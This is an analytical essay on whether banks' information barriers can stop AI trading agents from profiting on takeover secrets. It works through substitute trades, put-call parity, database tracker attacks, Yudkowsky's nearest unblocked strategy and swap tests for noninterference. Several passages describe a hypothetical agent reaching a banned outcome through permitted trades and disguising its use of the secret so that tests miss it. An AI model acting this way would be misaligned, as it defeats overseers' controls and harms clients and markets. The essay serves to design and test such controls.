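# Can information barriers contain AI agents that reach forbidden outcomes by substitute routes?

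## What an information barrier forbids, and how a substitute gets round it

An information barrier is a set of rules and systems that keeps restricted information from people or agents who could act on it. Banks and brokerage firms use these barriers, called Chinese walls in older texts, because one department often learns in confidence what another could trade on. Most of the restricted information in these firms is material nonpublic information (MNPI), meaning facts not yet public that would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade. News of a coming takeover is the textbook example, because a bidder usually offers more than the market price and the target's shares jump when the offer becomes public.

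Firms built these barriers for human staff, but they now also use AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task, such as by searching files or placing orders. An agent can read far more of a firm's files than any employee could, and it may need some of the restricted ones to do its work. A firm might therefore let the agent hold restricted information on condition that the agent does not act on it. It is unclear whether this can work, because the agent may be able to reach the same result through acts that the condition does not cover.

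Suppose a bank is advising a company on a takeover. The bank's AI agent has read the deal file and knows that the client will offer $52 a share for a target whose shares trade at $40. The same agent manages an investment portfolio, and the bank has told it not to buy the target's shares. Without that instruction, the agent could buy 10,000 shares for $400,000 and gain $120,000 if the price rose to $52.

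### Insider trading law and restricted lists

The American ban on insider trading grew out of Rule 10b-5, a general rule against fraud issued by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule does not mention insider trading, as *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) recounts. In 1961 the SEC held that insiders must either disclose what they know or not trade. In 1997 the Supreme Court extended liability to outsiders who trade in breach of a duty to the source of their information. The defendant was a partner in a law firm who had traded on news of a possible takeover bid. A bank that learns of a bid from its own client owes that client a similar duty of confidentiality.

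According to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, a US insider trading case requires a purchase or sale of securities on the basis of material nonpublic information (MNPI), in breach of a duty of trust, and with a culpable state of mind. Courts disagree about what "on the basis of" means. Some accept proof that the trader knowingly held the information, while others require proof that the trader used it. No reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

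Firms have a separate duty whether or not anyone trades. Since 1988 a federal statute has required US brokers to keep and enforce written procedures against the misuse of MNPI. NASD (1991), then the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the New York Stock Exchange jointly published a memorandum on the minimum those procedures must contain. Firms that do investment banking must keep a restricted list of securities that the firm and its staff may not trade, or may trade only within limits. They must also keep a watch list of securities that staff may generally trade, and the compliance department examines those trades closely.

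Firms usually circulate the restricted list to all staff but show the watch list to few people. This is understandable, because a company's sudden appearance on a list of banned trades hints that something is going on. The NASD memorandum likewise warns that a banker who asks a research analyst for help may reveal the deal through the scope of the request, so the firm may have to bring the analyst "over the wall" first. The firm then records the analyst's name and the date, and treats the analyst as a temporary member of the investment banking department. An AI agent that had never seen the deal file could draw a similar inference from an unexplained order not to trade one company's shares.

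### What AI agents do in banks today

Some banks have begun to connect agents to both internal information and the means of trading. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that agents at the Swiss bank UBS gather material from meetings, accounts and email, and can execute trades and money transfers once a human adviser approves. BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins and a human manager. Morgan Stanley, by contrast, has said that its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an account from FINRA, NASD's successor, Ruppert writes that US brokers are starting to explore trade execution agents, which analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions. The German firm Scalable Capital also lets private investors link their accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT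 and Claude, which can then execute trades, according to Faridi (2026) in *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios*.

It is hard to tell how deep this adoption goes. The AI company Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), but that use may be as limited as sorting email. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to treat banks' claims of adoption with caution, since the industry has no clear definition of it. The agent in the takeover example has more freedom than the large banks say they allow, although each of its powers is already in use somewhere.

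Michael and colleagues call it an obvious rule that a firm should not give a model MNPI about a company whose securities the model may trade. A careful bank would not do this deliberately, but it can still happen by accident. Michael and colleagues describe a risk of "cross-deal contamination", in which agents feed data from several active deals into one shared store and a model later retrieves or infers confidential information from another deal. Agents also choose much of what they read. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), an essay by a seller of legal AI, gives the example of a lawyer who asks an agent to check a single contract, for which the agent might pull 50 documents.

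Human approval, the safeguard at UBS, is of limited help here. An adviser who has not read the deal file sees only a plausible order for shares in, for example, one of the target's competitors, and has no reason to refuse it. Reading the file could reveal the connection, but it would also give the adviser MNPI.

### Barriers on access and on use, bans on acts and on outcomes

The bank's barrier can be an access barrier, which stops the agent from obtaining the information, or a use restriction, which lets the agent have the information but forbids acting on it. With an access barrier, the bank would withdraw the agent's permission to open the deal file, and the agent would manage the portfolio without knowing about the bid. With a use restriction, the agent would still read the file, perhaps because it is helping to draft the offer documents, but would be told not to use what it learns in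 its trading.

Both arrangements appear in Rule 14e-3, which the SEC adopted for takeover bids in its release *Tender Offers* (1980). The rule gives a firm a defence if it had reasonable policies to prevent violations. Its examples, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 240.14e-3*, include policies that restrict trades in the securities concerned and policies that prevent the people who make investment decisions from knowing the information. A restriction on trades is not enough by itself, because the firm must also show that the individuals who made the decision did not know the information.

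The bank must also decide what to forbid. A direct ban forbids named acts, such as buying the target's shares. An outcome rule forbids any act with a given effect, and might tell the agent to "take no step that would make anyone better off because of what is in the deal file." A use restriction can take either form. A bank that told its agent only "do not buy the target's shares" might believe it had imposed an outcome rule when it had imposed a direct ban.

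Direct bans are popular because they are easy to enforce. A simple program can compare every order with the restricted list and block the matches, without knowing why the agent placed them. An outcome rule is much harder to enforce, because someone has to estimate what each order would gain from the bid, and to do that they must know about the bid. They also have to decide how much gain is too much, since a portfolio that holds a broad slice of the stock market will gain a little from almost any takeover. If the agent sold shares to cancel out that gain, it would be trading on the deal file in order to obey the rule.

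Regulators have tended to lengthen their lists of acts rather than abandon them. Rule 14e-3 covers the target's shares, securities convertible into them, and options on either. The SEC examined nineteen brokers and called it an effective practice that some firms had widened their reviews to include credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults), total return swaps (contracts that pay whatever an asset earns), loans, warrants, bond options and the components of exchange-traded funds (SEC, 2012). SEC staff went further and wanted firms to consider "all instruments that may be used to profit from MNPI" (quoted in Pinedo, 2012, *Good Walls, Better Compliance*). That is close to an outcome rule, but it governs what compliance staff should review and doesn't specify which trades the firm must stop.

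### The agent's substitutes

A substitute is a permitted act, or a combination of permitted acts, that yields all or part of what a forbidden act would have. The instruction to the agent in the example forbids only one act, so the agent has several substitutes to choose from. The prices below are invented, but they give an idea of the sums involved.

The most direct substitute is an option on the target. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose the right to buy at $45 costs 50 cents. If the shares go to $52, the option is worth at least $7, a gain of at least $6.50. The agent could make its $120,000 with about $9,200 of options, whereas the forbidden purchase would have required $400,000. Under some conditions, a combination of options and lending reproduces a share's payoff exactly, a result that finance theorists call put-call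 parity. A person who bought an option on the target would break Rule 14e-3, but an agent that did so would not break the bank's instruction as worded.

Trading in the shares of linked companies is harder to police. A takeover may lift the price of the target's competitors if investors start to expect further bids in the same industry. Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses MNPI about one company to trade the securities of another whose price is linked to it. If a competitor's shares rose by 3 per cent on the news, the agent would need $4 million of them to gain $120,000, and they might not rise at all. This substitute is weaker than an option but less conspicuous, because the target's name does not appear in the order.

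A fund that holds the target dilutes the gain more predictably. If the target makes up 5 per cent of the fund, a 30 per cent jump in its shares raises the fund's value by 1.5 per cent, so the agent would need $8 million of the fund to match the gain from the forbidden trade. Few compliance officers would question a portfolio manager who bought an index fund.

The agent does not need to trade if it can recommend trades to others. At UBS, agents already send advisers thousands of alerts a day about clients' accounts. An alert could list the target among attractive shares and give reasons drawn entirely from published accounts. It would disclose nothing from the deal file but could still lead an adviser to buy. The profit would go to the adviser's clients and not to the agent's own portfolio, so whether the forbidden outcome has occurred depends on how the bank defined that outcome. British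 law makes it an offence for a person who has inside information to recommend a trade on the basis of it. The rule is in Article 8 of the market abuse regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which Britain kept after leaving the EU.

The last substitute, keeping shares the agent had planned to sell, leaves the least trace. Suppose the portfolio already contains 10,000 of the target's shares and the agent was about to sell them. After reading the deal file, it keeps them instead. It gains the full $120,000, as it would have from the forbidden purchase, without making a trade. Michael and colleagues note that in the United States, a decision to go on holding shares generally does not count as insider trading, even if MNPI prompted it, because the offence requires a purchase or sale. Article 8 of the British regulation covers some of these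 cases. A person who cancels an order to sell because of inside information commits insider dealing if they placed the order before they had the information. The article does not mention a person who never places the order.

### What the evidence has to settle

This example raises two separate questions, whether an agent can know something without using it and whether a ban on named acts prevents the outcome those acts would have produced. The answers can differ. An agent might ignore the deal file and buy the index fund for ordinary reasons, and the portfolio would still gain from the takeover. Or it might avoid every banned act while using the file to guide all its other trades.

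Mathematics can establish when permitted contracts add up to a forbidden one, and a precise definition of "use" can show what a test for use would have to measure. But a proof that a substitute exists does not show whether an agent would find it or want it.

Courts have spent decades distinguishing between having information and using it, and their rulings record what judges have accepted as proof of each. Their reasoning may apply only partly to software, because the defendants were people and firms with motives and memories that a court could examine. Enforcement cases against financial firms show, often in detail, how barriers failed in practice, but they cannot provide a failure rate because failures that nobody noticed never became cases.

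Market data can reveal some of the substitute trading that enforcement misses. If trading in competitors' shares or in funds rises before takeover announcements by more than chance would explain, somebody is probably using them as substitutes. But these data combine many people's trades, so they seldom show why a particular person made one.

Experiments on AI systems come closest to answering the question about use, because a researcher can change only what an agent knows and see whether its actions change. Researchers can't do this with a human banker. However, the experimental settings are artificial, and developers replace the models within months. Other experiments, which are relevant to access barriers, withhold a piece of information from a system and can show whether it works out the missing fact from other data. Documentation for the barriers that firms now sell or install for AI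 agents shows which acts and files a barrier covers, and therefore which substitutes it leaves open, but evidence that the barrier holds has to come from someone who has tried to get round it.

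## When a forbidden outcome can be built from permitted acts

An agent that is not allowed to buy a share can still get everything the share pays if it can trade options on the share and keep money on deposit. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic and applies to any share with suitable options.

### Building a share from options and cash

Suppose a share costs $100. A one-year call option with a strike price of $100 gives its holder the right to buy the share at that price, and costs $10.45. A one-year put option with the same strike price gives its holder the right to sell the share at that price, and costs $5.57. Money on deposit earns 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously, so $95.12 deposited today will be $100 when the options expire.

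To copy the share, the agent buys the call for $10.45, sells the put to another trader for $5.57 and deposits $95.12, for a net cost of $100. If the share is at $130 after a year, the agent uses its call to buy a share with the $100 from the deposit. If the share is at $80, the trader who bought the put will use it, and the agent has to pay the same $100 for a share worth $80. Either way, the agent ends up with one share for its original $100.

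| Share price after a year | Call | Put the agent sold | Deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | −$20 | $100 | $80 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $130 | $30 | $0 | $100 | $130 |

The same holds at every other price. Let S be the share's price at expiry and K the strike. The call pays S − K if S is above K, and otherwise nothing. The put costs its seller K − S if S is below K, and otherwise nothing. Together they always come to S − K, which may be negative, and the deposit adds K, which leaves S. Put-call parity is the relation that today's prices must therefore satisfy:

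share price = call price − put price + present value of the strike

In *Put-Call Parity*, Bemis (2006) writes the last term as Ke^(−rT), where r is the interest rate and T is the time to expiry. In this example, that term is 100 × e^(−0.05), or 95.12.

The combination has to cost the same as the share because traders would profit from any gap. If the combination cost only $98, a trader could buy it, borrow a share, sell that share for $100 and keep $2. A year later, the combination would supply the share the trader owed. Traders would repeat this until the gap closed.

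*The relationship between put and call option prices* (2012) points out that the argument requires no assumption about how share prices move. This matters for takeovers because a bid can lift a price by 40 per cent overnight. Parity also holds before the options expire, so if the share jumped to $140 next week, the agent could immediately sell its combination for $140.

Real contracts complicate this a little. A shareholder receives dividends and the holder of the combination does not, so the combination costs less by the present value of the dividends. Holders can also exercise many options early, which turns the equation into a range of permissible prices. Knoll (2008), in *The Ancient Roots of Modern Financial Innovation*, argues that the limits on prices are still strong enough for people to use parity to get round tax and regulatory rules. Trading costs used to be a bigger obstacle.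 Gould and Galai, in *Transactions costs and the relationship between put and call prices*, found that American option prices in 1967–69 fitted parity only if traders faced rather large costs.

### Loans without interest

Under put-call parity, any three of four instruments (share, call, put and deposit) can replace the fourth. Hans Stoll first described parity in an academic journal in 1969, but Knoll finds people using it two thousand years earlier to avoid bans on lending at interest. A lender who may not charge interest can buy the borrower's share for $100, buy a put for $5.57 and sell a call for $10.45. The lender pays $95.12 in total and receives $100 in a year, whatever happens to the share price. According to a legend that Knoll quotes from a corporate finance textbook, the nineteenth-century financier Russell Sage used this method to lend above the legal maximum rate, and bank examiners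 could not work out that the transaction was a loan.

Medieval English landowners did something similar with land. A landowner transferred the title to a financier for cash and kept the right to buy the land back on a fixed day, while the financier collected the rents. The financier earned the return on a loan without charging interest, but the arrangement differed from a loan because a landowner who paid late could lose the land altogether. The Chancery court eventually gave landowners a right to redeem their land after the deadline.

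The authorities sometimes noticed the resemblance. Wilson and Kim (2015), in *Put-call parity, the triple contract, and approaches to usury in medieval contracting*, conclude that medieval clerics had at least an intuitive grasp of parity, and that it influenced the Church's approach to business contracts. In 1997 and 1999, American bank regulators used the same insight to approve home finance for Muslims in which the bank buys the house and then sells or leases it to the client. American banks may not normally own such property, but the regulators accepted that these contracts were in substance loans.

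### When permitted contracts cover every outcome

Parity copies one contract. Ross (1976), in *Options and Efficiency*, showed that portfolios of simple options can also build up much more complex contracts.

Suppose a target's shares can end the year at only three prices: $40 if nobody bids, $52 if the bank's client bids and $60 if a rival bids more. A call with a strike of $40 then pays $0, $12 or $20, and a call with a strike of $52 pays $0, $0 or $8. An agent that buys two $40 calls and sells five $52 calls receives $24 if the client's bid stands and nothing otherwise. Three $52 calls pay $24 only if a rival bids more. If the agent holds a deposit that pays $24 in every case and sells both combinations, it receives $24 only if nobody bids.

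With these three building blocks, the agent can create any pattern of payments across the three outcomes, including the payments of the forbidden share. It can copy those with one call with a $40 strike price and a deposit that pays $40.

Economists call a market complete if traders can assemble every pattern of payments from the contracts on sale. Galvani's *Options and market completeness* summarises Ross's result that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, call options on a suitable asset make any market complete. Galvani and Troitsky (2010) explain that the asset must pay a different amount in each outcome. If the target's shares went to $52 no matter who made the bid, no option on them could serve as a bet on the bidder's identity.

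The general condition is easy to write down. Let f be the list of payments that the forbidden contract makes in each outcome, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the same lists for the permitted contracts. If there are quantities a₁, a₂ and so on for which

f = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …

then an agent free to hold the permitted contracts in those quantities can obtain f. A direct ban on the forbidden contract then takes away no outcome at all. It changes only the cost and convenience of reaching it. For the ban to do more, the bank would have to forbid so many other contracts that no combination of the rest adds up to f.

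*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes how a rule that treats equivalent assets differently makes their costs differ. Suppose a financial institution holds a $100 share, and regulation requires extra capital that costs $1, for a total of $101. An equivalent derivative, a contract whose value depends on the share's, requires less capital and costs $100.50. Traders close ordinary price gaps by exploiting them, but this one lasts as long as the regulatory difference does, which gives institutions a continuing reason to choose the derivative.

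A ban on the share goes further, but the agent's calculation is similar. In the bank's example, the forbidden purchase of 10,000 shares would have made $120,000. A substitute that cost 50 cents a share more to arrange would reduce that profit by $5,000.

No real market is complete, partly because somebody has to find it worthwhile to sell each contract. Satterthwaite quotes Ross's expectation that people would create options until the set-up costs outweighed the gains. Kreps explains how traders can fill some of the gaps by buying and selling a few securities often enough to cover a very large number of outcomes. An agent allowed to trade a share but not its options could imitate an option this way by adjusting its holding as the price moves. However, the method relies on prices moving in small steps, and a takeover announcement usually moves the target's price in one leap, before the agent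 can adjust.

### Substitutes that are only close

A bank can forbid every contract that depends directly on the target, including its shares, options and swaps. The agent must then rely on linked companies, whose shares move with the target's but not exactly.

Suppose the takeover lifts the target by 40 per cent and each linked share by 8 per cent on average. Unrelated news also moves each linked share, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The agent has three ways to gain $40:

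| Position | Average gain | Standard deviation from unrelated news |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in the target | $40 | not counted |
| $500 in one linked share | $40 | $15 |
| $20 in each of 25 linked shares | $40 | $3 |

The single linked share is a risky substitute. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gain will fall between about $10 and $70 in 95 per cent of cases. Spreading the same $500 over 25 such shares narrows that range to between $34 and $46, provided the noise in each is independent. Each $20 holding has a standard deviation of 60 cents. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of holdings, and 60 cents × √25 is $3. The agent needs five times as much money as for the forbidden trade, but it bears little extra risk, and each order is small enough to look unremarkable.

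Spreading the money helps less if the noise is shared. If all 25 shares respond to the same news in the same way, the standard deviation goes back to $15. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, it is about $10.80, and adding more shares barely reduces it. The agent could remove some shared noise with another permitted trade, such as betting against an index fund if the noise comes from the stock market as a whole. To remove noise specific to the industry, it would need a contract that tracks the industry but not the takeover.

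The calculation fails if the agent does not know which way the linked shares will move. A competitor's shares may fall instead of rising, for example because the merged company will be stronger. If a rise and a fall of 8 per cent are equally likely, the average gain is zero, however many shares the agent buys. An agent that buys both a call and a put option can profit from a large move in either direction. But at the prices used above, the pair would cost $16.02 for a $100 share, so an $8 move would not cover the cost if the agent held both to expiry. Options with less time to expiry would be cheaper.

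These percentages are invented. We would need market data to know how closely shares move together and whether people make such trades. But the arithmetic shows that a group of weak substitutes can be almost as good as a strong one.

### Two harmless totals and one salary

The same structure appears in databases, where the forbidden outcome is learning a fact and the permitted acts are questions. A statistical database holds confidential records about individuals but answers only questions about groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing to answer questions about very small groups almost never protects individuals, although database designers had believed it would.

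In their example, the database of an imaginary university department with twelve members rejects any question that covers fewer than two people or more than ten. Someone wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. A direct question about that group covers one person, so the database rejects it. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all the women, $90,000, and then for the total salary of all the women who are not professors of computer science, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

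The database needs its upper limit for the same reason. Without it, the questioner could subtract the total for everyone except Dodd from the total for everyone.

Denning and colleagues then removed the need to design new questions for each victim. They showed that any group of moderate size, which they called a general tracker, can be reused for anyone in the database. Suppose the group is the men in the department. The questioner asks for the combined salary of the men and Dodd ($119,000), and then for the combined salary of the women and Dodd ($90,000, since Dodd is already among the women). Together, these answers count Dodd twice and everybody else once. The questioner subtracts the total for the whole department ($194,000, from adding the separate totals for men and women) and is left with Dodd's salary, $15,000.

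Tighter limits do not solve the problem. When Denning and colleagues raised the minimum group size to four in this small department, no general tracker existed, but two groups used together still revealed what Dodd had given to political causes. They concluded that severe limits could make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

The database is vulnerable because it judges each question separately. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) criticised the access controls of the time for keeping no record of what a system had already disclosed. A program that checks each of an agent's orders against a restricted list has a similar defect. It would approve orders for all 25 linked shares, because none of them is a problem alone.

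Denning and colleagues proposed defences that change the answers instead of refusing more questions. A database can add random errors to its answers, or it can sort people into fixed blocks so that no combination of questions isolates anyone within a block. A bank cannot add errors to market prices, but it could imitate the fixed blocks by letting its agent trade only broad funds. The agent could still profit from the takeover, but the fund's other holdings would dilute the gain.

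### The nearest unblocked strategy

These examples show that substitutes exist, but an agent might not look for them. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an agent ranking possible actions by some measure would find them without intending to evade a rule. Suppose action X ranks first, and the programmers dislike X and add a penalty that covers it. When the agent searches again by the same measure, the top-ranked action is likely to be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

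Yudkowsky's example is an AI that tries to maximise human happiness. It begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a new drug that carries no penalty. After the programmers forbid it to administer any drug by force, it considers building a separate machine or paying humans to do it, and then running an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes able to consider more options.

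The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some similar way, so that its reasons for choosing a forbidden action also favour close substitutes. Second, the setting must be too complex for anyone to list all the substitutes. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent, but nobody can do that for drugs. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is complicated, but programmers can define checkmate, so they do not need an endless series of patches.

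A trading agent that seeks high returns fits the first two preconditions well, since it selects trades for their consequences and can choose from thousands of securities. Whether it fits the third is less clear. "No profit from the deal file" is a much narrower aim than human happiness, but less exact than checkmate because it depends on what the agent would have done without the file, and that requires a definition of use.

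Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko did something similar in a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships out of battle to carry fuel. Eurisko suggested using warships for this, so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers then made these swaps slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

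Yudkowsky proposes replacing the list of forbidden acts with a list of permitted ones, so that the agent can take only kinds of action that people have examined in advance. This would help a bank, since an agent that may trade only 50 approved securities cannot use a contract that nobody thought of. However, someone still has to check what the approved securities can do together, and the list might well include an index fund that holds the target.

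### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in a comment on the Arbital page but drew a different conclusion. He thought a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to ad hoc penalties was so obviously doomed that sensible people would not build it. He therefore took the argument as a reason to reject that type of design, and thought it might not apply to others, such as agents that choose actions people would approve of. Yudkowsky replied that such agents would probably turn out to maximise something too, once someone specified how they worked.

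AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could learn from the patches. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. From these two rules, the robot could infer that it should not break any vases. Armstrong hoped that enough patches of different kinds would let an AI infer restrictions that nobody had written down. He left open whether this was possible, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

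Arbital's page answers that, because human values are so complicated, a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover every way an action can be bad, even if the rule seems simple to a person. For example, "poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has no simple chemical description.

That answer is weaker for the bank's rule than for human values in general. Lawyers have written a lot about why a ban on buying a target's shares should extend to its options, and a language model has probably read some of this in training. A few examples may be enough for it to recognise that buying an option on the target breaches the rule's purpose. An index fund would be harder to judge, because sensible people disagree about it. A model that recognises a rule's purpose may still not follow it.

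### What has to be true for the agent to switch

The bank's ban fails in the way Yudkowsky describes only if the agent still aims for the outcome, has a close substitute, and can switch to it easily. Two American tax rules show how much the last two conditions matter.

Investors whose shares have risen owe tax when they sell. In the 1990s many avoided the tax by keeping the shares and buying contracts that cancelled all further gains and losses, which locked in the profit without a sale. Congress responded by taxing people who had hedged their shares completely. Many then moved to "collars", pairs of options that leave the owner exposed to small price changes but not large ones. Collars are a good human example of a nearest unblocked strategy. They were still on a list of tax avoidance methods that experts compiled for Senator Ron Wyden, which Tax Notes reproduces.

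The other rule, from 1999, concerned hedge funds. Investors had been buying derivatives that copied a fund's returns, because profits on the derivatives were taxed less than profits from the fund itself. Congress removed this advantage from any derivative that passed on "substantially all" of the fund's gains and losses. The statute explicitly listed the combination of a bought call and a sold put.

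David Schizer compared the two rules in *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001). The rules used the same wording, and in theory investors could have avoided either by accepting a slightly different return. In practice, they commonly avoided the rule on shares but rarely the rule on hedge funds. They wanted the outcome just as much with hedge funds, but securities dealers could not supply the derivative they needed.

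Brennan and Schizer (2024) report in *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* that investors later found ways around the hedge fund rule, and that a case with billions of dollars at stake was awaiting a decision.

Brennan and Schizer also examine a more sophisticated way for officials to identify close substitutes, the "delta" test, which measures how much a derivative's value changes when the underlying asset's price changes by a dollar. The copied share described above would have a delta of one. Many experts regard the test as the best available, but Brennan and Schizer show that taxpayers can distort the result by adding a condition to the contract, such as one that ends it if the price reaches a certain level. Brennan and Schizer would instead compare the derivative's value with the asset's value. If a bank wrote an outcome rule for its agent, an agent that knew how the bank measured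 closeness could likewise choose trades just beyond the limit.

AI agents probably face lower switching costs than the investors in these cases. Part of the cost of avoiding a rule is the time advisers spend finding and pricing alternatives, and an agent can assess 25 shares almost as easily as one. But the agent still needs someone to sell it the contract, permission to sell options and enough money for a weak substitute. A bank can use these requirements to limit the agent without predicting which substitute it will choose. In the earlier example, limiting the agent to $100 of linked shares would reduce the average gain from $40 to $8.

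The agent's aims are harder to control. Here, an agent "wants" the takeover profit if that profit would improve the measure it uses to choose trades. Expected return, which most portfolio managers are supposed to pursue, is such a measure. An agent that includes the deal file in its estimates will therefore rate the linked shares highly, even if it has never considered how to get round the ban. If it made its estimates without the file, it could still buy the same shares, but the takeover would give it no reason to do so.

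## What it would mean to hold information without using it

An agent that ignored the deal file would trade the same way whatever the file contained. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for computers on which some users handle secrets that others must not learn. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains it by imagining two runs of the same machine, one with every command users entered and one without the commands of the users who handle secrets. If the other users see the same outputs in both runs, no information from the users with secrets has reached them.

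For the bank, the secret is the deal file, and the outputs are the agent's orders, alerts and messages. Let s be the contents of the file, x everything else the agent receives, and a what it visibly does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the definition has to compare probabilities. The agent does not use the file if

P(a | s₁, x) = P(a | s₂, x)

for every a, every x and every pair of possible files s₁ and s₂. The agent also helps to draft the offer documents, which ought to depend on the file. The bank therefore has to leave those documents out of a, and make sure that nobody who trades can read them.

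Unlike a direct ban, noninterference compares what the agent does with what it would have done if the file had been different. One agent may use the file in deciding to order a competitor's shares, while another places the same order without using it, so no list of banned orders can separate the two cases. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* says that nobody can capture security in general "by simply outlawing certain behaviours". Rushby also observes that it is easy to satisfy the letter of an access rule while defeating its purpose.

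### The swap test

A swap test turns the definition into an experiment. The bank runs the agent many times, with the actual deal file in half of the runs and a placebo file in the other half, and keeps everything else the same. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, developed the theory behind such tests to study how websites use visitors' data. They proved that a system violates noninterference exactly when changing the secret input, with the other inputs fixed, has a causal effect on the visible outputs, so the bank can test whether an agent uses a secret with the same methods researchers use to test whether a drug affects mice.

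In this invented example, the bank has told the agent not to buy the target's shares, and then makes 100 runs with each file.

| What the agent does | Real file | Placebo file |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the target's shares | 0% | 0% |
| Buys a linked share | 62% | 41% |
| Sells target shares it already holds | 8% | 30% |

The agent never breaks the ban, but with the real file it buys the linked share 21 percentage points more often and is much less likely to sell the target's shares. Only the file differed, so either the file or chance must explain these differences.

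Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The bank takes all 200 runs, 103 of which include a purchase of the linked share, and shuffles the labels "real" and "placebo" among them. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the two groups differ by 21 points or more. In this example, about one shuffle in 200 produces a difference that large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

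The test does not show which purchases depended on the file. The agent would have bought the linked share in about 41 of the 100 real-file runs even without the file, so the file accounts for at least about 21 of the 62 purchases. But these may look exactly like the others. That would be a problem for a court that required proof of use, because the case might concern a single trade.

The bank can detect the agent's substitutes without predicting them. Tschantz and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Guha and colleagues changed the profiles of imaginary web users and recorded the advertisements Google showed them. A profile that suggested a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools, a connection few people would have thought to check for.

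However, the test detects only substitutes that depend on the secret, so an agent that buys an index fund in 70 per cent of runs with each file will pass.

### What the test needs

First, the bank needs enough runs to distinguish the 21-point gap from chance. The margin of error on the gap is about 14 points with 100 runs of each kind, but it would be about 30 points with 20 of each, which is too wide. The runs also have to be independent. If the agent keeps notes from one run to the next, what it learned from the real file may influence its trades in a placebo run.

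The placebo has to be credible. Tschantz and colleagues describe a scientist who handles only the mice that receive a drug, and so cannot tell whether the drug or the handling harmed them. A blank page would create a similar problem, because the agent might trade differently after reading any long document about a takeover. A better placebo would match the real file's length and format but describe a bid for an unrelated company, with share prices that match the public record. One placebo tests only one alternative, but noninterference covers every pair of files, so the bank should also test files that describe a bid at $60 and a bid that the client has abandoned.

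Finally, the bank has to count every action, including alerts to advisers and decisions to do nothing. But if it tests 100 kinds of action separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five will appear to depend on the file by chance, even if none does. One solution is to have a second program guess which file the agent had from the complete record of each run. If the agent did not use the file, the program could not be right more than 50 per cent of the time in the long run. In the example, it could reach 60.5 per cent by guessing "real" whenever the agent bought the linked share and "placebo" otherwise.

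The bank also has to decide what to include in the system it tests. Tschantz and colleagues could not observe what advertisers told Google, so they treated Google and its advertisers as one system. A bank could test its agent together with the advisers who receive its alerts, since an alert may affect trading only through the order an adviser then places.

A swap test can show that an agent uses information, but it cannot prove that the agent doesn't. Tschantz and colleagues showed that no test that sees only a system's inputs and outputs can establish noninterference with certainty. For example, the agent might act only on bids more than 50 per cent above the market price, and the bank might never have tested one.

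### Secrets the agent works out for itself

The swap test can also fail if the agent learns of the bid from somewhere else. Suppose the agent's calendar lists meetings with the target's lawyers. The agent might infer the bid from these and buy the linked share in 62 per cent of runs, whichever file it is given. The bank would find no sign that the agent used the file, although the agent was trading on the secret.

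In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a program uses a secret through a proxy if an intermediate step in its calculation is strongly associated with the secret and affects the output. One of their examples is a department store that used customers' purchases to predict which customers were pregnant, then advertised baby products to those customers. Datta and colleagues accept that a system with a lot of data can often infer such facts. They require only that it "simulate ignorance", either by not making the inference or by not letting it affect decisions.

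A program can disguise this kind of use. In a variation on the example, the store also sends the advertisements to people who are not pregnant and never look at advertisements. Receiving one is then no longer associated with pregnancy, even though the store still relies on its prediction. A trading agent could similarly buy linked shares just as often when there is no bid, but in tiny amounts.

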